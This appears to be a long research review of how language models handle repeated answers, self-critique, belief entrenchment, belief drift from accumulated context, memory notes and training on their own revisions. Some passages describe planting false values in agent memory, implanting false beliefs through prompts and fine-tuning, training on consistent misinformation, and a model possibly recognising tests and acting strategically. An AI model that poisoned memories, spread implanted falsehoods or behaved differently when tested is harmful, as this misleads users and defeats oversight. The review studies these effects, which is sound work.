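People often ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. It works well when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. For example, three correct attempts out of eight are enough if the other five all give different answers, but not if those five give the same wrong answer.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how reasoning affects this. The same Qwen3 model can answer with its reasoning mode on or off, so Althoubi could compare the two without changing the weights. Two sizes of the model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times each in both modes. For every question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, picked at random, were the same:

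chance of a match = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is the number of those equal to *a*. If four of six wrong attempts give 12 and the other two give 15, the chance of a match is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47.

Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model on MATH-500. Reasoning also made the model right more often, so the questions it got wrong were fewer and probably harder. But when Althoubi used only questions the model had got wrong at least twice in both modes, reasoning still raised the chance of a match in all nine comparisons with enough data.

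When a reasoning model gives the same answer several times, this is weaker evidence that the answer is right than it might seem. Majority voting remained at least as useful overall, because it could go wrong on fewer questions. With reasoning, the share of questions that a model got right in fewer than half of its attempts fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, voting captured about a quarter of the remaining room for improvement in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

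*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) also looked at repeated answers to 100 questions that people find easy. In one, someone has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and must choose whether to walk or drive. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking got 80.3% of its answers right, but it was right in all ten attempts on only 74% of the questions. Thinking raised accuracy by about three percentage points for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On three of the questions, all eight models were wrong in every attempt.

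### Putting the answers side by side

Models are much better at noticing a conflict when they can see both parts of it at once. When Ajayi and colleagues showed models two versions of the same statement together, the GPT-5.4 models chose the better one 95.8% to 99.4% of the time. The models therefore usually knew which version was better, even when their separate choices didn't reflect it. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 25% to 74% of curves that never fell, since a curve can fall at any of its six steps.

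Several systems therefore store a model's answers and compare them. BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores a model's yes-or-no answers and its confidence in each. It also has a list of rules, such as that all mammals have hair. When the answers break a rule, a program called a solver looks for answers to flip that would reduce the conflict, while keeping the model's total confidence in the flipped answers as low as possible.

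Suppose a model is 95% sure that whales are mammals, 90% sure that mammals have hair and 70% sure that whales have no hair. The solver rejects the last belief because it is the weakest, and all the answers are then true. If the model were instead 95% sure that whales have no hair and 60% sure that they are mammals, the solver would reject the true belief that whales are mammals. The answers would be just as coherent, but two of the three would be false. A solver provides an external check on whether the answers are coherent, but it relies entirely on the model's confidence to decide which of them are true.

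BeliefBank also adds related stored answers to the context of each new question, so the model can take them into account. In the researchers' tests, which used questions about plants and animals, the combined system became more consistent and more accurate.

In maieutic prompting, which Jaehun Jung and colleagues described in 2022, a model is prompted to explain why a claim would be true and why it would be false, then to do the same for each explanation. The method gives special weight to statements that the model accepts and whose negations it rejects, and a solver then finds the set of true and false labels that fits best. It doesn't need a stored list of rules. On true-or-false questions about everyday knowledge, it was up to 20% more accurate than other ways of prompting the same model.

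In 2023, Kassner and colleagues combined the two ideas. Their system starts from the possible answers to a question, has the model write statements that would support each one, and measures how strongly the model believes those statements. The statements and the links between them form a belief graph. A solver then selects which beliefs to drop. The method raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points but left overall accuracy about the same.

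All three systems used models from before reasoning models became common, so a current model might need less help. In each system, the model wrote the statements and a program with fixed rules chose which to give up, whereas a self-critique loop leaves both jobs to the model. The program had no bias toward the first answer, but it could find only the conflicts that the written statements and rules exposed.

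Paleka and colleagues built a system that repairs forecasts in a similar way. It prompts a model for forecasts on related questions, then adjusts them to fit together. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks that the system had used, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. They can also still disagree with one another. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a reworded version and 70% to a rewording of that. Averaging each forecast with the next gives about 55% for the original question and 65% for the first rewording.

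### Adjusting principles and cases to each other

A solver can accept or reject a statement but can't rewrite it, whereas people often resolve a conflict by changing what they mean. Suppose someone believes that lying is always wrong, but also that it is kind to tell a woman with dementia that her husband is at the shop. They could decide that the lie is wrong after all, or that their principle was about deceiving people who could make use of the truth. If they revised the principle, they would have to test the new version on other cases, such as a patient who wants to know a bad diagnosis, and perhaps revise it again.

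Philosophers call the end point of this process reflective equilibrium. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) traces the idea to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of logic, and to John Rawls, who made it popular in ethics. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) explains that both the principles and the judgements about cases can be revised. Narrow reflective equilibrium adjusts only these two to each other, while the wide version also considers background theories, such as what psychologists have found about how the wording of a case affects people's judgement.

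Critics object that this process may only make someone's existing prejudices more consistent, and that two people can reach different but equally coherent views. Defenders answer that independent evidence from other fields can overturn even a strong intuition, and that people can still compare rival views by how much they explain. The objections also apply to a model, which could make its answers agree with one another while basing them on a bad starting point.

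Some training methods look a little like this. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. But Brophy points out that the model can't revise the principles, so only its answers change. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) adds that optimising a fixed mathematical objective isn't the same as reconsidering principles and judgements.

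*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. It treats reflective equilibrium as a search for the most coherent set of beliefs, runs algorithms for that search on language models, and links greater coherence to greater accuracy. The paper doesn't show whether a model can notice a conflict, write a better principle and apply it to new cases, as the person in the dementia example does.

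An experiment on this would have to give a model several cases, ask for a verdict on each and a principle, and let it revise either. It would also have to test the principle on cases the model hadn't seen when writing it. Otherwise a model could pass by adding an exception for every difficult case. "Lying is wrong, except to dying people with dementia who ask about their husbands" fits the example but gives no guidance about a patient who asks for a diagnosis.

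## Whether longer reasoning follows the evidence or hardens the starting view

A model's answers can all agree because they share the same mistaken starting view. Reasoning will correct that view only if the model's beliefs follow the evidence as it writes, whichever way it leaned at first. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answer, because the rules of probability limit how a rational belief can change.

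### What a rational change of mind looks like

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that a patient has an infection. A test comes back positive for 80% of people who have the infection and 20% of people who don't. The doctor should expect a positive result 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A positive result would raise the probability of infection to about 90%, and a negative one would lower it to about 37%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the average is

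0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.70

which is where the doctor started. If the doctor expected the test to leave the probability at 75% on average, they should believe 75% already.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale: its expected future value is the same as its present value. For beliefs, this means that

E[change in belief | starting belief = *p*] = 0, for every *p*

Stated precisely, the rule that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update requires only that the average change be zero. The doctor's belief is more likely to rise than to fall, but a fall would be larger.

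The same rule applies to a model that reasons without new evidence. If it could predict that reasoning will usually make it more confident in its first view, it should either start out more confident or give less weight to the reasoning.

The Martingale Score is the slope of the line, introduced earlier, that predicts the change in a belief from the starting belief. Suppose the slope is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05. A belief of 0.8 then rises by 0.03 (0.1 × 0.8 − 0.05), a belief of 0.2 falls by 0.03, and a belief of 0.5 does not change. The scores that He and colleagues report are for single steps of reasoning, and small changes can add up over many steps. If the same line applied at every step, a belief of 0.6 would reach about 0.76 after ten steps.

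### How much models drift towards their first view

He et al. tested six models on three kinds of question. The first were forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, about events that happened after the models' training data ended. The second were contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it. For the third, the model read the abstract and reviews of a machine-learning paper and decided whether a conference should accept it.

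Each model answered separately with no special instructions, with a prompt to think critically about its own opinion, and with a prompt to argue only for what it already believed. The models wrote a chain of thought in 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. The score was positive in 51 of these, and 48 of the positive scores were statistically significant. The three negative scores all came from paper review with the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, which is odd because that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment.

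The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for contested opinions. At these rates, beliefs that start at 0.8 and 0.2 move apart by about 0.02 per step on a forecast and 0.06 on a contested opinion. The paper review average seems to count the three negative scores as positive. With their signs restored, it is 0.057.

Telling a model to think critically made almost no difference. Across the whole experiment, the average entrenchment score was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. For forecasts alone, the average chain-of-thought score fell from 0.031 to 0.018, but nearly all of the drop came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt to argue for the existing belief had a larger effect, doubling the forecasting score to 0.062.

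He and colleagues also had two copies of the same model debate each question from opposite sides. Overall, they found less entrenchment in debates than in chains of thought, and on forecasts none of the 18 debate scores differed reliably from zero. In paper review, though, the average debate score was 0.143, higher than for chains of thought. Debate and chain-of-thought scores aren't strictly comparable, because a turn in a debate may contain more argument than a step in a chain of thought.

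DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the main comparison, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others, and its beliefs were more likely to move towards the truth. This counts against the idea that long reasoning hardens the starting view, but it is only one model, and He and colleagues say they didn't study reasoning models systematically. They also didn't vary the length of the reasoning, so their results can't show whether longer reasoning makes entrenchment worse.

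### Whether entrenchment makes forecasts worse

A model that becomes more confident in its first view will do better if that view was right. To check whether entrenchment did harm, He and colleagues compared the scores with the accuracy of the forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

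Setups with larger absolute Martingale Scores had worse Brier scores. When models wrote chains of thought about forecasts, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to one worse than 0.25. The link remained after the researchers controlled for the model, the prompt and other differences between setups. This doesn't establish that the link is causal, as they claim, because the prompt that increased entrenchment also told the model to leave out every opposing argument, which could harm a forecast in other ways. For paper review, they acknowledge that they didn't establish a link with accuracy, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

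On average, reasoning also moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth. This is consistent with the other results, because a model can learn something from its reasoning and still improve less than it should by leaning too far towards its first view.

### What the score could be measuring

The beliefs in this study are those of a judge model, usually GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and gave its own probability after each step. A persuasive argument could therefore raise the score by shifting the judge's estimate.

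The judge could also mistake a change of tone for a change of view, because models often open cautiously and conclude firmly. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.8 on one question and 0.2 on another, but its cautious openings read like 0.75 and 0.25. The judge would record a rise of 0.05 on the first question and a fall of 0.05 on the second, which gives a slope of 0.2, about twice the average for contested opinions.

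He et al. argue that judge bias is very unlikely to explain their results, because other judges gave similar ratings. Ratings from three other models correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and ratings from two people, who rated 20 and 18 problems, correlated at 0.88 and 0.72. But this agreement shows only that the judges read the text in similar ways, and they could all be mistaking cautious wording for doubt. A better check would be to stop the model being tested at several points in its reasoning, have it state a probability each time, and see whether those probabilities drift as GPT-4o's ratings do.

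Random errors in the ratings would push the slope down, so they can't explain the positive scores. If the judge rates an opening too high, the next rating will usually be lower, which looks like a move away from the starting view.

Even if the ratings were perfect, a positive slope could have an explanation other than reasoning that hardens the starting view. The slope should be zero only if the starting beliefs match how often things turn out to be true. Suppose a forecaster's first guesses are too timid, so that events it rates at 60% happen 80% of the time and events it rates at 40% happen 20% of the time. Good reasoning would move these beliefs away from 50%, and the slope would be positive. This explanation is less likely for forecasting, because higher slopes were linked to worse forecasts. Contested opinions had the highest scores in the study, but those scores are the hardest to interpret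 because there are no outcomes to compare the opinions with.

Repeating a conclusion isn't necessarily entrenchment either. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, most reflections confirmed the first answer, but that answer was usually right.

### Writing an essay for one side

A model that drifts towards its first view may be influenced by its own earlier text. Researchers can test this by assigning the side it argues. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about statistics. They then told the model that it was starting an unrelated task and should ignore the essay, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales covering his leadership, his effect on Russia, his handling of the economy and how far-sighted he was.

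In the first study, with 50 essays of each kind, the ratings shifted in the direction the essays argued. Compared with the average after the statistics essay, the average rating was about one standard deviation higher after an essay in favour of Putin and about one standard deviation lower after an essay against him.

The second study used 900 conversations and varied how the researchers asked for the essay. In half of the requests, they told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the others, they said it could choose freely, but that they already had plenty of one kind and needed the other.

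| Average rating of Putin, in standard deviations | After an essay for him | After an unrelated essay | After an essay against him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told which essay to write | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.91 |
| Told it could choose | 1.24 | 0.01 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two kinds of essay was 1.76 when GPT-4o had no choice and 2.32 when it nominally had one. Most of the effect therefore came from the essay, and the offer of a choice made it about a third larger. The effect of choice hardly changed when the researchers controlled for Claude 3.5's ratings of the essays' quality and how positive they were about Putin, so better essays didn't explain it.

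Lehr and colleagues describe the effects as enormous compared with those in people. They calculate effect size by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread within each group. In a human experiment, that spread includes the differences between people, but here it includes only the differences between repeated runs of one model. A modest change in the ratings could therefore produce a very large effect size, so the comparison with people is little help in judging how much GPT-4o's ratings changed.

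GPT-4o wrote the essay from what it already knew. Writing it might still have brought useful facts to bear on the model's rating of Putin, but the rating moved in opposite directions depending on which side the researchers assigned. The assignment was not evidence about Putin, yet anyone who knew it could predict which way the rating would move, and the martingale property rules out such predictable changes.

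### Whether it matters who wrote the essay

Lehr and colleagues link their results to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when they act against their beliefs. On this theory, someone who freely writes an essay they disagree with reduces the discomfort by moving closer to the essay's position. If an employer ordered them to write it, they can blame the employer and keep their view. The researchers accept that earlier text could sway later ratings without anything like dissonance. But they argue that such an effect shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice, and the effect was larger when it nominally had one. Lehr made the same argument about positive text on Putin in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025). The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has some functional counterpart of a human sense of self, but they don't claim that it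 is conscious or feels discomfort.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, replied that the result can be explained without a sense of self. They repeated the first study three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or received it in the user's message. The ratings moved towards the essay's position either way, including when the researchers put everything into a single block of text and changed only the label for who wrote the essay.

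This is strong evidence against the idea that the model has to write the essay itself for its ratings to change. It doesn't explain why a nominal choice made the effect larger, because Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, in which every request offered a choice. They point out that everything a model does depends on its context, and that small changes in wording often have large effects. Wording could well explain the larger effect, since the two requests in the second study differed in several sentences. Testing this would require many versions of each request, including some that changed the wording but not whether the model had a choice.

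In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny treating the model as human. They say they had described the behaviour only as mimicry, and that new data invalidate the evidence in the critics' letter.

For self-review, the basic essay effect matters more than the dispute about choice. A model that has written a one-sided defence of an answer will probably judge that answer more favourably afterwards, even when told to ignore what it wrote. Passing the text to a fresh copy of the model may not help, because the ratings shifted in the same way when the essay came from the user. This differs from Tsui's finding that models correct a plain mistake more often when it appears in the user's message. A model can check the answer to a sum, but it has no similar way to check a rating of a politician.

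### The same experiment with people

Psychologists have used the essay experiment on people since the 1950s and 1960s, mostly with small groups. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a far larger version, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They modelled it on a 1983 experiment that found a huge effect with ten people in each group.

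In most laboratories, the students wrote for up to five minutes in favour of raising their own tuition fees. An experimenter reminded some of them that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. The experimenter simply told others to begin. A third group also had a choice, but wrote about other issues a university committee might look into. Afterwards, everyone rated their agreement with the fee increase from 1 to 9.

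The experiment found no effect of choice. Students who had a choice gave an average rating of 2.60, and those who didn't gave 2.66, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. With 3,822 people in this part of the analysis, the experiment would very probably have detected even a small effect. The students had noticed the difference in treatment, since those with a choice rated their freedom to refuse at 6.50 out of 9 and those without one rated it at 4.44.

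Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) found in *When Replication Fails* that students who argued for higher fees were less opposed to them afterwards than students who wrote about something else, whether or not they had a choice. The arguments for higher fees may have been new to a student, though not to GPT-4o, so some of this change could be a reasonable response to them. The students also had to argue for one side, so this result differs from the claim, which failed to replicate, that explaining how a policy works moderates opinions.

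Critics of the replication say that a rating of 4.44 is near the middle of the scale, so the students without a choice may still have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues answer that ratings were even higher in the no-choice groups of nine earlier studies, which researchers still reported as support for the theory. Pauer and colleagues, in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), reanalysed the data and found that students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they said they had felt free. But they looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and students who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt less free and also been harder to persuade.

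These results weaken the case that GPT-4o was behaving like a person. Lehr and colleagues considered the effect of choice the most human part of its behaviour, and thought that changing its views without a choice was untypical of people. But in the largest human experiment, people changed their views even without a choice, and having one made no difference. GPT-4o may have learned the effect of choice from writing about dissonance, and so have reproduced the theory more than human behaviour, but nobody has shown this.

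### Long conversations and long documents

A model may read far more text in a day of use than a single essay. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked the same questions again.

For the discussions, they paired models from different developers on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In one dilemma, street artists have a permit to gather but not to use loudspeakers, and the city must decide whether to let them perform. The two models argued for ten rounds. Before and after, each model had to choose between a statement for and a statement against, and separately rated its agreement from 0 to 100.

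GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7%. This appears to be the share of questions on which its choice between the two statements changed, so it doesn't mean that its views moved 54.7% of the way to the other side. A model that went from 55 to 45 on the scale would probably change its choice, while one that went from 95 to 60 would not. Geng and colleagues measured the size of the movement as

movement = final rating − first rating, if the first rating was below 50
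movement = first rating − final rating, if it was above 50

so a positive number means that the model moved away from its original side. GPT-5 moved by 29.2 points on average.

| Model | Choices changed after a discussion | Average movement in a discussion (points out of 100) | Choices changed after reading | Choices changed after web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
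| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 19.1 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The researchers chose questions on which models tend to disagree, and wrote the dilemmas so that no option was obviously right. Models would change their minds less often on ordinary questions, and some of these close choices might have changed if the researchers had just asked the same question again. Changing one's mind after a good argument can also be right, but the study has no correct answers against which to check whether it was.

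In both the entrenchment study and the discussion study, the model's belief moved towards whatever the recent text argued for. When a model reasons alone, that is often its own first view. In the discussions, GPT-5's opponent always argued for the other side, which may explain why GPT-5 moved away from its first view instead of becoming entrenched. GPT-5's movement was also predictable from where it started, which suggests that it was too confident at first, too easily swayed later, or both.

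The reading test used 51 political questions on subjects such as gun control and the death penalty. Models read and summarised up to 80,000 words by or about political thinkers and historical figures, half of them conservative and half progressive. After the reading, Grok 4 changed its answer 27.2% of the time. Geng and colleagues attribute this in their summary to texts from the opposing position, though the reading list covered both sides. Answers generally moved towards the politics of the text. Conservative texts had more effect, probably because the models' first answers leaned progressive and had more room to move in a conservative direction. When the models did their own research on the web, they mostly collected short extracts and summaries, and changed fewer answers.

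Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to evidence about the question. For each of ten political questions, they blanked out the sentences in a text that were closest in meaning to the question. With three conservative texts in full, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers. It changed 87% when the 10 most relevant sentences were blanked out and 90% when 200 were. They conclude that the overall slant of a text matters more than what it says about the issue.

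In the opposite test, Grok 4 read only the 10 most relevant sentences and changed 77% of its answers. So a few relevant sentences were enough to produce most of the effect, even though the rest of the book could produce it without them. Each percentage is based on only about 30 answers, and a book with 200 sentences removed may still contain plenty of argument about the issue in different wording. If Grok 4 did change its view on gun control after reading a book that no longer contained anything about guns, it was following the author's politics rather than the evidence.

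## Whether a written revision lasts

When a model revises its view in writing, the revision exists only in its context. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so the revision is lost when the conversation ends unless somebody stores the text or trains the model on it. A person who changes their mind while writing may still hold the new view the next day without rereading what they wrote.

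Suppose a model writes in one chat that whales are mammals, that mammals have hair and that whales have no hair. The user points out the conflict, and the model replies that whales do have a little hair. When someone else asks in a new chat whether whales have hair, the correction isn't in the model's context. If the model would have answered no 70% of the time before the first chat, it will still answer no 70% of the time.

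### Notes carried into later conversations

Some applications have the model write notes, then put them into the context of later conversations. A note that whales have a little hair would probably correct the answer in the new chat. But if the model had instead resolved the conflict by deciding that whales aren't mammals, the note would carry that mistake into every conversation that used it.

*MemDoctor* (2026) measured the damage a bad note does by planting wrong values in a model's memory. These errors raised the model's failure rate by 43 percentage points. The model cited the bad record in 97% of its wrong answers, and 80% of the planted errors were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. Failures rose by 68 points when the model had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer, so it helps to keep the original evidence alongside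 the note.

Deleting a bad note isn't enough if the model needs the information. *StateWise* (2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks) on 150 cases. They succeeded 80.7% of the time with a correct record and 45.3% with no record. Having no record was only modestly better than having a wrong one.

A correct note can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tools that had changed since they last used them. Between 60% and 73% of the agents' memory files recorded the old way of using the tool. The agents still needed their memory because the new tasks referred to earlier ones. Without it, they succeeded only 3–10% of the time. Adding a newer note doesn't always help. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes cases in which an old memory still affected the answer even though the agent had recognised the newer one.

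Errors can spread from one note to the next. According to *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), an agent may use a faulty record as an example, make a similar mistake and store that as well. When the researchers added noise to the memory of a driving agent that couldn't store new records, its performance dropped quickly. This shows that bad records do harm, but not that they lead to more bad records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes the same process and cautions that errors don't inevitably grow.

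How long an error lasts also depends on the model and the kind of note. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), mistakes about a user's preferences lasted longest in one small model, and mistakes about plans lasted longest in another, partly because the planning mistakes changed later questions.

### How firmly a model holds what it reads

A model can use a note without being very committed to it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared false facts in a prompt with false facts added through training. One of their 24 facts was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For the prompted version, they used the most convincing of 20 prompts written by another model. For the trained version, they fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

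Both versions generally used the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But the prompted model often gave them up when another model argued against them for four turns. The trained model usually kept them, even after the researchers told it that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to close this gap. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, and then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the model acted on such a fact without mentioning its source 9% of the time before training and 86% of the time after training on 10,000 facts. But when users pushed back, the trained model still abandoned the facts more often than a model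 trained on each fact directly.

A stored revision is therefore probably easier to undo than a trained one, which is an advantage only if the revision was wrong.

### What should happen after training

Training on revised text changes a model's weights, so the effect can appear in a new conversation even without a note. The three views lead to different predictions about what the model will do in that conversation.

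| View | In a fresh context, after training on its own revisions, the model should |
|---|---|
| Writing exposes mistakes | Give more accurate and consistent answers, including to related questions it never revised |
| Self-review mostly repeats or defends the first answer | Give its old answers more reliably, whether they are right or wrong |
| Correction needs an outside check | Improve where an outside signal helped to choose the revisions, and little elsewhere |

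DeepSeek-R1 and SCoRe fit the third prediction, since both used known right answers in training. The methods below use less outside information, or none.

### Training on critiques and revisions

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a model's self-critique to produce training data. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. They then gave the model a fixed instruction to say how its answer was harmful, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. After another instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advised against hacking.

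The researchers repeated the critique and revision four times for each of about 183,000 requests, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time. They then paired the original requests with the revised answers, left out the first answers and the critiques, and fine-tuned a model on these pairs and on ordinary helpful answers. The model therefore learned to give the revised kind of answer without writing a critique first.

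A scoring model trained on human judgements rated the answers as less harmful but also less helpful after each revision. The effect carried over to new conversations, in which people found the model trained on the revisions less harmful, but also less helpful, than the helpful model that had written them. A later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model compared answers using the principles, reduced harm further.

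The critiques may not have mattered much. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and asking it for a rewrite without a critique worked about as well. Critiques made a clear difference only in smaller models. Much of the improvement probably came from the human-written instructions. This partly supports the third view, although nobody checked the individual revisions.

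Bad revisions can last too. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied the method to Llama 3-8B. The model's harmlessness score improved by 40%, but its helpfulness fell by 9%. The model also showed signs of collapse, which the paper attributes to training the model on its own poor output.

### Training on statements that fit together

Constitutional AI aims to make answers less harmful, not more consistent with one another. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) trains models for consistency directly. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. The method starts with a statement, has the model write others that it implies or contradicts, and asks the model how likely each one is to be true. It then chooses the most probable set of true and false labels that has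 no contradictions.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to "Meiji was the last emperor of Japan". It gives 10% to an implication, "Japan has had no emperor since Meiji", and 90% to a contradicting statement, "Meiji's son became emperor". If the model labelled each statement separately, it would call the first and third true, which is inconsistent. The method compares

first statement true: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006
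first statement false: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324

In the top line, the implication has to be true and the contradicting statement false. In the bottom line, each can take whichever label is more likely. The method therefore rejects the first statement, even though the model had rated it as probably true. This resembles the belief graphs described earlier, except that the model then trains on the result. It learns the statements labelled true and, for fact-checking, also learns to label the others false.

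With no outside labels, this raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on a set of factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the step that removes conflicts, accuracy was 77.5%. The model was also less likely to accept two claims that couldn't both be true, such as that Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The share of these pairs in which it called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Training only on the starting statements the model had rated likely, with no implications or contradictions, lowered that share almost as much, to 20.4%. So training the model on its own judgements made it more consistent in fresh contexts, but the extra statements it wrote added little on this test.

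Writing out implications helped more when the researchers supplied new facts. If Britain gets a new prime minister, for instance, the correct answer to who the prime minister's spouse is changes too. After ordinary training on 10 new facts, the model correctly answered 0.7% of questions about their consequences, compared with up to 41.7% when it also trained on implications it had written. With 1,000 facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. In another test, models learned who a celebrity's mother was and then had to name the mother's child. Training on written implications raised accuracy from 2.2% to 48.3%.

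This is good evidence for the first view's claim that written reasoning can improve answers to related questions in a new conversation. But the method spreads the claims it starts from whether or not they are true. Many of the new facts in the first test were deliberately false, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use the technique to train a model on consistent misinformation.

### Scoring answers together

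Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models on relations between answers much more widely. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss a conflict between two answers that both look reasonable. They propose a consistency function that takes several questions and answers together and returns 0 if the answers fit and −1 if they don't. Training could then maximise

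usual training objective + λ × average consistency

where λ sets how much consistency counts.

Suppose one user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and another asks the same question but adds that they think it is 14. The correct answer is 7. If the model outputs 7 for the first user and 14 for the second, it scores −1, because the user's opinion shouldn't change the answer. It scores 0 if it outputs the same answer for both, whether that is 7 or 14.

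Pres and colleagues discuss several objections to consistency training. One is that somebody still has to specify which answers should agree. They reply that judging whether two answers conflict is usually easier than writing consistent ones. Another is that a model could avoid contradictions by saying as little as possible, so they suggest continuing to reward helpful and specific answers. They accept that the training might make models too rigid for tasks that depend on context, and say more research is needed to find out when.

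They also consider a safety objection. To behave consistently everywhere, a model might develop a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it and act strategically. They answer that a consistent model that describes its own behaviour accurately should be easier to audit. This only works if the descriptions are honest, and they acknowledge that consistency alone doesn't guarantee honesty.

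### Why coherence might bring accuracy

The example with 14 shows that two answers can agree and both be wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* tries to explain why making answers fit together should nevertheless tend to make them more accurate. It uses "coherence" in a special sense, to mean how probable a pretrained model finds a whole set of answers:

log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second answer, given the first) + …

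In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries. But mayonnaise on both is the more common combination, so it is the more coherent pair of answers. To find such combinations, a model can repeatedly replace one answer with a new one, written with the other answers in its context.

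The theory assumes that the order of the answers doesn't affect their total probability, which is only roughly true of language models. It also assumes some known right answers. For a rule that balances agreement with those answers against coherence, the paper proves a minimum accuracy that holds with probability 1 − δ. In slightly simplified form, it is

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4*B* + 2.9 + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*]

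*N* is the number of known answers, and *B* measures, in bits, how improbable the complete set of right answers is under the model. With 10,000 known answers and 99% confidence, the minimum is about 80% if *B* is 100, but 37% if *B* is 1,000.

So coherence helps to the extent that the model already assigns the truth a relatively high probability. According to the main theorem, a guaranteed minimum of this kind is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces the right answers. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process, but notes that the highest guaranteed minimum doesn't necessarily mean the best results in practice.

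The intuition is that a false answer can look plausible by itself but fit badly with much else the model has learned. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive maths solutions, and a very small model gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities when it read each solution separately. The honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how well solutions to related problems predicted one another.

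In another experiment, a model with a billion weights repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths questions, using its other answers as context. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, and from about 30% to 40% on separate questions. In early versions of the experiment, pushing too hard for coherence led some runs to settle on answers that were coherent but poor, so the researchers took half of the new answers from the model's original context to keep it from drifting too far.

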